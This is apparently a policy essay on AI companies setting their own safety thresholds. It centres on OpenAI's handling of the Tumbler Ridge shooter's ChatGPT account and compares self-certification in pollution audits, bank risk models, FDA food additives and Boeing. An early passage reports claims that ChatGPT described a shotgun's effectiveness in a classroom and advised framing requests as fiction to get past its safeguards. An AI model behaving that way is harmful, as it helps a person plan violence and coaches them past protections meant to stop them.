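On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

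OpenAI explained its earlier decision in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the user's ChatGPT account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find "credible and imminent planning", its standard for a police report.

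The Wall Street Journal reported that she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police. According to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, staff decided against a report because they saw no credible and immediate threat. British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI, gives a different account. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the reviewers did find a credible risk and recommended a report, but that the company's leaders declined because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". If The Logic's account is right, the standard was probably at fault. If British Columbia's is right, who had the final say was also a problem, as it is when a chief executive can overrule a safety committee about a model.

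According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, OpenAI explained its caution by arguing that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived unannounced.

OpenAI may also have been correct that nothing was imminent in June. US prosecutors have charged an American man with conspiring in the attack. They allege that he and the attacker discussed preparations from November 2025, and that in January she asked whether he would report her if she attacked her old school. But a person can be dangerous long before an attack is imminent. OpenAI's standard suited an emergency and was a poor fit for someone who might act months later.

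The police had information that OpenAI lacked. They had visited the home several times about her mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had once seized firearms there, which they later returned to their lawful owner. An officer who knew this might have taken her conversations more seriously than OpenAI's reviewers did. Nobody can show that a report would have prevented the attack, and *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (Bruno, 2026) warns against assuming that it would.

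The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. She used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had released her name, despite having a system for detecting banned users who return. O'Leary promised to improve that system, but the steps she listed did not include warning other AI companies about banned users.

ChatGPT may also have answered requests it should have refused. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT vividly described a shotgun's effectiveness in a classroom and advised her to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). British Columbia criticises OpenAI's guidelines for telling the model to "assume best intentions". If these claims are right, OpenAI missed a chance to act without having to decide whether to call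 the police.

### How OpenAI changed its standard

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now cover users who may pose a risk of imminent violence even if they don't discuss a target, means and timing in their conversations. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

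It is unclear when the change took effect. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", which would be before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the new rules started but got no answer. The date matters because, if OpenAI was already using the looser criteria before 10 February, it could have found this account by reviewing its old bans.

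Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would now review previously flagged cases and pass on any that met the new standard. OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to the news site BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Such a review would be worthwhile because someone the old standard missed may still be dangerous.

OpenAI announced its changes under heavy pressure. Ministers had left a meeting with the company disappointed, and the justice minister had threatened new legislation, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. The old standard had failed in this case, but a company that changes its rules after a tragedy may start reporting too many people. When it fails to report someone dangerous, families can sue and speak to the press, whereas people it reports wrongly may prefer to keep it private.

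### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning to kill someone. A detector scans their conversations and correctly classifies 99% of dangerous users and 99% of innocent ones. It catches 99 of the 100 dangerous users, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,999,900, or about a million innocent people. A flagged user therefore has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous.

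The detector works as designed, but innocent users outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than there are real threats. Statisticians call this a base-rate problem.

Human reviewers can help. Suppose two people in turn check each case that is still under suspicion, that each is also right 99% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to one another's and to the detector's:

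| | Dangerous people still under suspicion | Innocent people still under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 99 | 1,000,000 |
| After the first reviewer | 98 | 10,000 |
| After the second reviewer | 97 | 100 |

If the company waits for both reviewers, about half of its reports will be right. If it lowers its threshold and reports everyone the first reviewer still suspects, it catches one more dangerous person and reports another 9,900 innocent ones. Real reviewers would do worse because their mistakes are related. A novelist's draft that the detector wrongly flags may mislead them too. The first reviewer also has to read the private conversations of a million innocent people, nearly all of whom the company will never report.

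This is a strong argument against reporting people automatically, but a much weaker one against reporting the Tumbler Ridge account, which employees had read and debated after a detector flagged it. An outsider judging that decision would want to know how many accounts reach that stage each year and how many of their owners turn out to be dangerous, but O'Leary gave neither figure.

A wrongful report may frighten a troubled teenager or expose someone's private life to the police, and too many reports would leave the police less time for real threats. Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group, argues that users who know a company may pass on their chats will avoid sensitive subjects. Hannaford adds that the police could receive messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy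 objects that mandatory reporting applies only once harm is close. It points instead to safer design and risk assessment, which could stop these situations from developing.

### The duty placed on therapists

Therapists face a similar choice between a patient's privacy and a stranger's safety, but they don't set the standard alone. In 1969 a patient at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

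Her parents sued. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when they conclude that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. This may mean, for example, warning the victim or calling the police. The duty also applies when therapists *should* have reached that conclusion by the standards of their profession, so they cannot escape it by setting themselves a very high threshold. The state legislature later limited their liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

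Mark Stacey, whose wife was one of the Tumbler Ridge victims, has invoked this duty against OpenAI. OpenAI replied on 18 November that the duty does not apply because neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026).

There are good reasons to treat OpenAI differently from a therapist. A therapist has training, knows the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers read a stranger's messages. A therapist with 100 patients who wrongly suspects 1% of them makes one mistake, while a company with the same error rate and 100 million users makes a million. Still, OpenAI already asks people to read conversations and decide whether to call the police. A court could ask whether those reviewers took reasonable care without treating them as therapists.

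The therapists' duty might not have required a report here anyway. OpenAI told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, so it could argue that there was no identifiable victim. The more useful feature of *Tarasoff* is that therapists apply a standard they did not write, and a court can later examine whether they applied it properly.

### Lawsuits and legislation

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to report the account. Families began suing in April 2026, and British Columbia followed in September. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the families, rejects comparisons with an ordinary online search. He says in WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) that chatbots validate and amplify what mentally ill people tell them. On this view, OpenAI overlooked a warning and its product also helped make the danger worse.

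OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province also disputes OpenAI's use of privacy as a defence. OpenAI's privacy policy for users in Canada allowed, but did not require, it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public.

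OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that the US constitution's free speech guarantee protects conversations with chatbots and that the company had no duty to call the police. It makes a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The California judge will hear OpenAI's separate request to move the Tumbler Ridge litigation to British Columbia on 17 December.

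The public will soon be able to see more of the evidence. On 3 December the judge refused to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The parties must file largely unredacted versions of the lawsuits by 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

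Canada's parliament is considering an online safety bill, C-34, that would impose duties on chatbot companies. By Hannaford's account, they would have to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to crisis services. They would also have to disclose their criteria for reporting people to the police. Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill was in committee in early December, when MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the minister responsible had cited Tumbler Ridge in defending it. It still has to pass both houses.

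Hannaford opposes the bill partly because a company cannot find the dangerous conversations without scanning all of them. In *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the law firm Osler interprets the bill as not requiring companies to search proactively for harmful content. A company would probably need some monitoring to interrupt a violent conversation, although OpenAI was already scanning for violence in 2025 without this law.

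### Should a company write the standard alone?

As Hannaford describes it, the bill would make companies publish their criteria but still let them choose the criteria. This would be an improvement, because Canadians could argue about a standard before it failed. It is harder to decide how many innocent people a company should report to catch one additional dangerous person. OpenAI's technical knowledge doesn't settle that question, just as it doesn't settle where to set thresholds for models.

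Governments may also struggle to write the standard. The law professor Emily Laidlaw told The Logic that if the government gets involved, it will have to define the threshold "very narrowly". A vague legal duty backed by large fines could be worse than OpenAI's old rule, because a company would protect itself by reporting almost anyone.

A government could set the criteria after consulting police, mental health experts and privacy advocates, and leave companies to apply them. Companies could then still act quickly, which matters when a threat is imminent. Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed going further and letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa. Those experts would have no stake in OpenAI's reputation, but outsiders would see more private conversations.

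Regular checks on a sample of cases might intrude less. The sample would have to include cases where the company banned a user but did not report them, because the police cannot tell from the reports they receive what a company has missed. An inspector could read the conversations in each case with the names removed, and ask for a name only if the company seemed to have made a serious mistake.

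## Why might a developer misjudge its own case?

A developer can misjudge a user, a rival or its own model because its tests are weak or its staff are rushed. Judging its own case adds problems that honest staff and better tests would not remove.

### Different stakes

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model that has a probability p of causing a disaster. The company gains b from the release and loses l if the disaster happens. Its expected loss is p × l, so it expects to gain overall if p is less than b/l. For society as a whole, the release is worthwhile only if p is less than B/L, where B is the total benefit to everyone and L is the total harm to everyone if the disaster happens.

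These limits can be far apart because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a release would earn a company $10 billion, while a disaster would destroy the company, which is worth $100 billion. Society, including the company, would gain $50 billion from the release and lose $10 trillion in the disaster.

| | Gain | Loss in a disaster | Highest acceptable risk | Expected result if the risk is 3% |
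|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10% | Gain of $7 billion |
| Society | $50 billion | $10 trillion | 0.5% | Loss of $250 billion |

Nobody in this example has misread a test. The company and the public agree that the risk is 3%, but the company has no financial reason to stop until the risk is 20 times what society should accept. (If a disaster would also wipe out the $10 billion gain, the company's limit falls slightly, to about 9%.)

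Making the company pay for the harm it causes would help, up to a point. If it had to cover all the damage from a $20 billion accident, it would take that damage as seriously as the public does. But damage above $100 billion would bankrupt the company, and any further harm would cost it nothing. In the example, it would pay for only 1% of the disaster.

The nuclear industry has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how a 1957 US law, the Price-Anderson Act, caps the industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can get. The cap helps victims receive money quickly, but it doesn't limit the harm. An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, argues that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards, which no one could do after an existential catastrophe.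 The article calls for the government to license frontier AI in advance, and for executives who carelessly certify a model as safe to face civil and criminal liability. Executives would then have more to lose, because they could go to prison even if the company went bankrupt.

Liability can still influence a company long before a catastrophe. US courts can find a company negligent for skipping a reasonable precaution, even if nobody in its industry takes it. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver because one was cheap compared with the cargo lost, even though most tugs had none. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could use voluntary AI standards in a similar way. A developer that skipped a cheap safeguard could then lose in court even if all its rivals had skipped it.

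Reputation mostly matters for smaller failures. Customers and recruits may leave after an incident that did little damage in itself, so the company has reason to prevent it. In a catastrophe, the company would lose everything anyway, so the threat to its reputation adds little. Larger companies have more to lose. Common Dreams puts Anthropic's valuation in its planned share sale at nearly $2 trillion. A company worth that much with only $10 billion to gain would stop at a risk of 0.5%, exactly where society should. But a larger company probably also gains more from each release. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel. If a long pause could ruin a company by itself, the company has less to lose by going ahead.

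Leaders may also care about people outside the company, and a catastrophe could kill the leaders and their families too. Suppose the company in the example cares modestly about others, valuing each dollar of their gain or harm at 10 cents of its own. Its gain rises to $14 billion and its possible loss to $1.09 trillion, so its limit falls from 10% to about 1.3%, which closes most of the gap.

A mission can also raise the limit. If the same leaders believe that beating a careless rival is worth another $200 billion to the world, their limit rises to 3.1%. Outsiders would struggle to check that figure, as with the earlier arguments about rivals. The model therefore shows that the public's safety depends heavily on how much a company's leaders care about other people and on what they believe about their rivals. It doesn't predict that every developer will be reckless, and OpenAI's decision to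 rate Astra as Critical despite some doubt suggests that more than money was involved.

### Reading the evidence from one side

We have assumed so far that the company knows the risk. In practice, the company has to estimate the risk, and people tend to interpret evidence in their own favour.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) studied this with a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Ninety-eight business students worked in pairs, one randomly assigned to each side. Both read the same 27 pages of case papers and knew that the other had read them too. They then predicted how much a judge who had seen the same papers had awarded, and earned a reward if they were close. Finally, they had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and each side paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement.

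The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs who received no further instructions, the motorcyclist's side predicted an award that was on average $21,783 higher than the driver's side predicted. The students were paid for accuracy and had no reason to exaggerate, so they probably believed their predictions. The disagreement was expensive, and 35% of these pairs never settled.

An earlier experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues, tested whether it matters when people learn which side they are on. According to Autor's (2006) lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, some participants learned their side before reading the case papers, while others read the papers, predicted the award and judged what would be fair, and learned their side only just before negotiating. Participants who knew their side from the start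 settled less often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory with largely the same result. The researchers' explanation is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

A developer always knows which side it is on before it reads the evidence, and this can bias its judgment. It could partly reduce that bias by writing down in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold, or by asking staff to judge results without telling them whose model produced them. Anthropic's move away from tests named in advance left more room for this bias.

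In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), a review of their research, Babcock and Loewenstein attribute self-serving bias to selective evaluation of information. Anthropic rechecked its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 in a one-sided way, which made the same bias possible, whether or not anyone was biased.

Professionals can show this bias too. The review includes a field study in which teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania did so. Stark and Milyavsky write that lawyers and law students are, on average, prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness when they represent a side. Being hired by a company may affect outsiders' judgement in a similar way. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, describes research in which psychologists assessed the risk posed by criminal defendants. Given the same facts, those who thought the prosecution had hired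 them gave higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. An outside tester working for a developer may need protection from the same influence.

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. In earlier work by Babcock and colleagues, people who had been warned expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were not. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. In the 1997 experiment, this cut the average gap between the two sides' predictions to $4,676, and only 4% of those pairs failed to settle. Anthropic already has a team that looks for weaknesses in its risk reports. But the students had to find the weaknesses themselves, and a chief executive may find it easier to dismiss a list that someone else wrote, so it might be worth asking the chief executive to write one.

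These experiments are only a rough guide to how a developer behaves. Autor lists the participants' inexperience and the low stakes among the reasons for caution. A lawsuit also has an opponent who disputes the claims and a judge who eventually rules on them. A developer that wrongly finds a model safe may face no consequences for years, and so never learn that its judgement was poor. Some employees may instead expect to find danger, because they joined a safety-minded company out of fear of AI. But the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic was to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

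A developer judging its users may be more likely to see danger where there is none. Autor also describes an experiment in which students questioned suspects about a mock theft. Some students were told that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others that 20% were. People who later listened to recordings judged 40% of the suspects questioned by the first group guilty and 30% of those questioned by the second, though the difference could be due to chance. A company's reviewers see only accounts that a detector has already flagged, so they too begin with a reason to suspect the user.

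### When several companies can act

Even if every company were unbiased and cared only about the public good, the number of companies would still be a problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers situations in which any one of several parties can take an action that affects everybody.

Suppose five firms could each release a model that would do more harm than good. Each studies the question separately and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the chance that at least one releases the model is about 41%. With ten firms, it would be about 65%. In general, if N firms each make this mistake with probability e, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − e)^N.

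Bostrom and colleagues assume that each firm's estimate of the benefit is as likely to be too high as too low, so the firms may be right on average. But the most optimistic firm decides what happens, and with more firms the highest estimate tends to be further from the truth. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

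In 1939, for example, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a huge explosion. He first resolved to tell no one, and other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which helped start Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim to know whether Rotblat was wrong to speak up, but one scientist's fear of a rival was enough to end the silence.

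Overly cautious mistakes matter much less. If a model would do more good than harm, and each of the five firms has a 10% chance of wrongly holding it back, the public will almost certainly still get it, because the chance that all five hold it back is only one in 100,000. But a firm that correctly refuses to release a dangerous model can't stop the others from releasing it. If each firm has a 10% chance of wrongly releasing such a model, and one commits never to do so, the chance that at least one firm releases it falls only from 41% to 34%.

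The problem reverses when any one party can block an action. Suppose a pause would be worthwhile but works only if all five firms join. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 41% chance of failing. Similarly, if any of five regulators could veto a model and each had a 10% chance of rejecting a good one, they would block 41% of good models. Adding vetoes makes a process more cautious but not necessarily more accurate.

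The 41% figure also assumes that the firms' mistakes are unrelated, but the firms read much of the same research and sometimes use the same outside testers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a faulty test misleads all five, and that each firm's remaining mistakes are independent and bring its total chance of error to 10%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 28%. If all their mistakes were shared, it would be 10%. But a shared mistake would lead all five to go ahead together, leaving no firm to object.

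If the mistakes are independent, a majority vote would be a powerful remedy, because the chance that at least three of five firms are wrong is less than 1%. Firms that can't hold a vote could demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each of four firms should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation above zero. Scientists have also coordinated in practice. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They did so until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

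One objection is that people who acted alone in the past often seem to have been right. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. Scientific pioneers often defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most of his peers presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a little extra boldness helped. Neither reply settles what the historical record shows. For AI, I would want to know whether a mistake could be undone. Scientists can correct a wrong theory more easily than a company can recall a model that people have already copied.

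Another objection is that cooperation can make powerful groups more powerful. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a criminal cartel that any one of its bosses could destroy by leaving. Society is better off if the bosses struggle to cooperate. Five AI companies voting on what the public may use could also abuse that power, even if they made fewer mistakes about danger.

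Developers would also be an odd group to hold the vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting a vote to those able to act leaves out people who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never developed the ability. It also leaves out everyone else the project will affect.

### The right to decide

Suppose a developer avoids all these mistakes. It correctly estimates that a model has a 0.3% chance of causing the disaster in the earlier example, which is below society's limit of 0.5%, and the release is worthwhile on balance. The people who might die still haven't agreed to the release, and many of them may gain nothing from the model. A surgeon who is right that a patient needs an operation must still ask the patient first. Common Dreams complains that the public bears the risk of frontier AI "without ever having been asked".

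The philosopher John Locke linked bad judgement to the lack of a right to judge in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He imagined people living without a government, each free to punish anyone who had broken the moral law. He accepted that they would favour themselves and their friends and punish others too harshly. His remedy was a common judge whose authority rests on people's consent. He applied the same standard to kings, because subjects in a dispute with an absolute ruler have nobody else to appeal to.

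Locke allowed people to defend themselves by force when an attacker gave them no time to go to a judge. A developer that shuts down a runaway model in the middle of the night could make a similar argument. The argument is much less convincing from a developer that has spent months preparing a release, because it had time to ask for an outside judgment.

Thomas Hobbes, writing a few decades before Locke, argued that if one side may judge a dispute, fairness requires letting the other side judge it too, even if the first would judge perfectly. A developer that claims the right to decide how much risk the public should bear would have to explain why its rivals, or the public, don't have the same right.

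One reply is that people put each other at risk all the time without asking, as drivers do to pedestrians. But drivers need a licence and must obey speed limits they did not set, so the comparison supports letting companies take some risks more than it supports letting them choose the limit on those risks.

Vermeule (2012), a Harvard law professor, argues more broadly in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* that the rule against judging one's own case should not be treated as absolute. He points out that American public institutions break it constantly: members of Congress set their own salaries, judges rule on lawsuits about judges' pay, and many agencies write rules, investigate violations and then decide the cases. He regards impartiality as one good among several, which a sensible system will sometimes give up for something more valuable.

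The people who know most about a subject often have a stake in it, so choosing judges with no stake may mean choosing judges who know less. In 1975 the US Supreme Court allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges, partly because a ban on combining these roles would have disrupted too many procedures that worked well. The need for speed can also justify accepting a judge with a stake. Alexander Hamilton defended the president's power to pardon traitors, even though a president might misuse it to protect accomplices, because a quick pardon could end a rebellion and Congress might take too long to meet.

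Sometimes no impartial judge exists. If Congress decides the limits of its own power, it judges its own case, but if the Supreme Court decides them, the Court is also ruling on its own power. Vermeule therefore thinks that anyone who objects to someone judging their own case must also show that a better arrangement is available. A government that took over decisions about AI would have interests of its own too, including staying ahead of other countries.

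This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the old legal rule settles the matter, but a weaker defence of the way developers judge themselves now. Vermeule is writing about public bodies, which have powers under a constitution and answer to voters, courts or each other. He also stresses that other safeguards can make up for a biased judge. For example, Congress could still remove a president who pardoned an accomplice. A developer's board might likewise dismiss a chief executive who released a dangerous model, but that would be little help after a catastrophe.

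Vermeule also gives the example of local tennis tournaments, where players often decide for themselves whether a ball was in or out because referees for every match would cost too much. Each player has some reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate with unfair calls. Towards the end of a match, there is less time to retaliate and the crucial points are at stake, so players make more calls in their own favour. The organisers bring in referees for the final rounds. A developer judging a weak model is somewhat like a player in an early round, since a bad call does limited damage and there will be other chances to correct it. Paying for an outside judge makes more sense as models become more dangerous.

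## What happened when other industries certified their own safety?

An outside judge may be little better than one with a stake in the outcome if the company chooses and pays the judge. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own judges for years, until the state regulator and a group of economists tried a different arrangement and measured the results.

### Who pays the checker

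Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to file a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could serve the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile mill cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

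*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, picked at random, entered a new system in which the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned more.

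The colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where auditors did not expect it. For soot and other particles from boiler chimneys, they got very different results from the auditors:

| Readings under the old system | Auditors | Engineering colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
| Just within it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors.

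Emissions fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at about one factory in ten.

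Because the changes came as a package, nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus itself had an effect. Duflo and colleagues think each change depends on the others. A factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen if nobody repeated the readings, and repeat readings would help less if auditors still had to please factories to get their next job.

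### Who calculates the risk

Bank regulators have tried a form of self-assessment in which they approve the company's method in advance. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators would like. Under international rules called Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. Supervisors had to approve every model, and the bank had to have used it internally for at least three years.

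*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this option. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time. The banks also estimated default risks for loans still under the older rules, where the estimates did not affect capital requirements.

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Average predicted default rate | Actual default rate, lowest and highest year |
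|---|---|---|
| Estimate affected capital | 1.8% | 2.1% to 3.0% |
| Estimate did not affect capital | 2.6% | 1.9% to 2.6% |

The rules required less capital for the loans in the first row than for those in the second, but the first-row loans lost slightly more of their value (0.51% versus 0.49%).

The two groups of borrowers may have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from several banks in the same year. Estimates of the same company's chance of default were typically 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement (for example, 0.71% to 0.78% instead of 1%). If the rules had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

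Both groups of loans went through the financial crisis, so the crisis is not a good explanation for the difference between them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, so they seem to have known these loans were risky. They understated risk most when they had little capital to spare.

Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing outright fraud. The banks did not simply lower an existing estimate when a loan moved to the new rules, and the error was larger for loans they made after the reform. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people can gain from it. Supervisors had approved and reviewed the German banks' models, but the banks still skewed their risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues feared AI companies might.

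### Who chooses the experts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a food additive before anyone sells it, unless qualified experts generally recognise it as safe. Congress wrote this exception in 1958 with ingredients like vinegar and flour in mind. The FDA has since let manufacturers decide for themselves whether a substance qualifies, and they don't have to tell the agency.

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined all 451 safety notices that companies voluntarily sent the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety decision in 22% of cases, and an employee of a consulting firm it had hired did so in 13%. In the rest, the decision was made by an expert panel that the manufacturer or its consultants had picked. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels,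 and 225 panels included at least one of the ten most frequent panelists.

One defence is that few people have the necessary expertise. Neltner and colleagues doubt this because a professional body had certified 1,200 food scientists. They accept that experienced panellists may know the rules better than newcomers. They also acknowledge that they did not show any decision was wrong, so their study is weaker evidence than the studies of factories and banks.

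Companies that don't notify the FDA about a substance may not have checked its safety at all. In 2010, after reports of serious injuries and deaths among young drinkers, the FDA asked four companies whether they had established that caffeine was safe in alcoholic drinks, and none had. Neltner and colleagues found no other case in those 15 years in which the FDA asked for a safety decision that a company had not sent it.

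Advice has not helped much. In 2017 the FDA published draft guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest. Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini (2023), in *Out of balance*, found that none of the panels convened from 2018 to 2020 followed it. Seven people held 46% of all panel seats between 2015 and 2020. A manufacturer that did not like the FDA's questions could also withdraw its notice and sell the ingredient anyway. (Neltner worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for stricter rules, but the counts come from public records.)

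On 10 August 2026 the US health department, HHS, announced a proposed rule that would make notification compulsory, with comments open until 9 December. The change would be limited, because companies could still sell a substance while the FDA reviewed it. *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026) reports that FDA officials confirmed in October that they would keep the exemption from prior approval. Even a company that failed to notify the FDA could keep selling, though the agency would be more likely to investigate it (Mondaq, *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule*, 2026). Manufacturers would not at first have to send safety data for the 1,000 or more substances already on the market without notice.

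A court may strike down even this notice requirement. The FDA wrote in 2016 that it lacked express authority to demand notices, and it now relies on implied authority, according to National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026). California's law on AI safety frameworks makes a similar compromise by requiring disclosure, which lets a regulator see what companies have decided but leaves the decisions to them.

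### What Boeing's regulator did not learn

Aviation has the strict numerical standards that AI lacks, and the regulator writes them. But the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot itself inspect every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to certify much of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this for its 737 MAX.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

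Boeing first designed its MCAS software to move the plane's horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised this to 2.5 degrees so the software would also work at low speeds. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know did not learn of the change in time, and MCAS did not appear in the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

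A congressional investigation also found, in a 2020 report, that Boeing's safety case assumed pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents in that role said they had perceived undue pressure.

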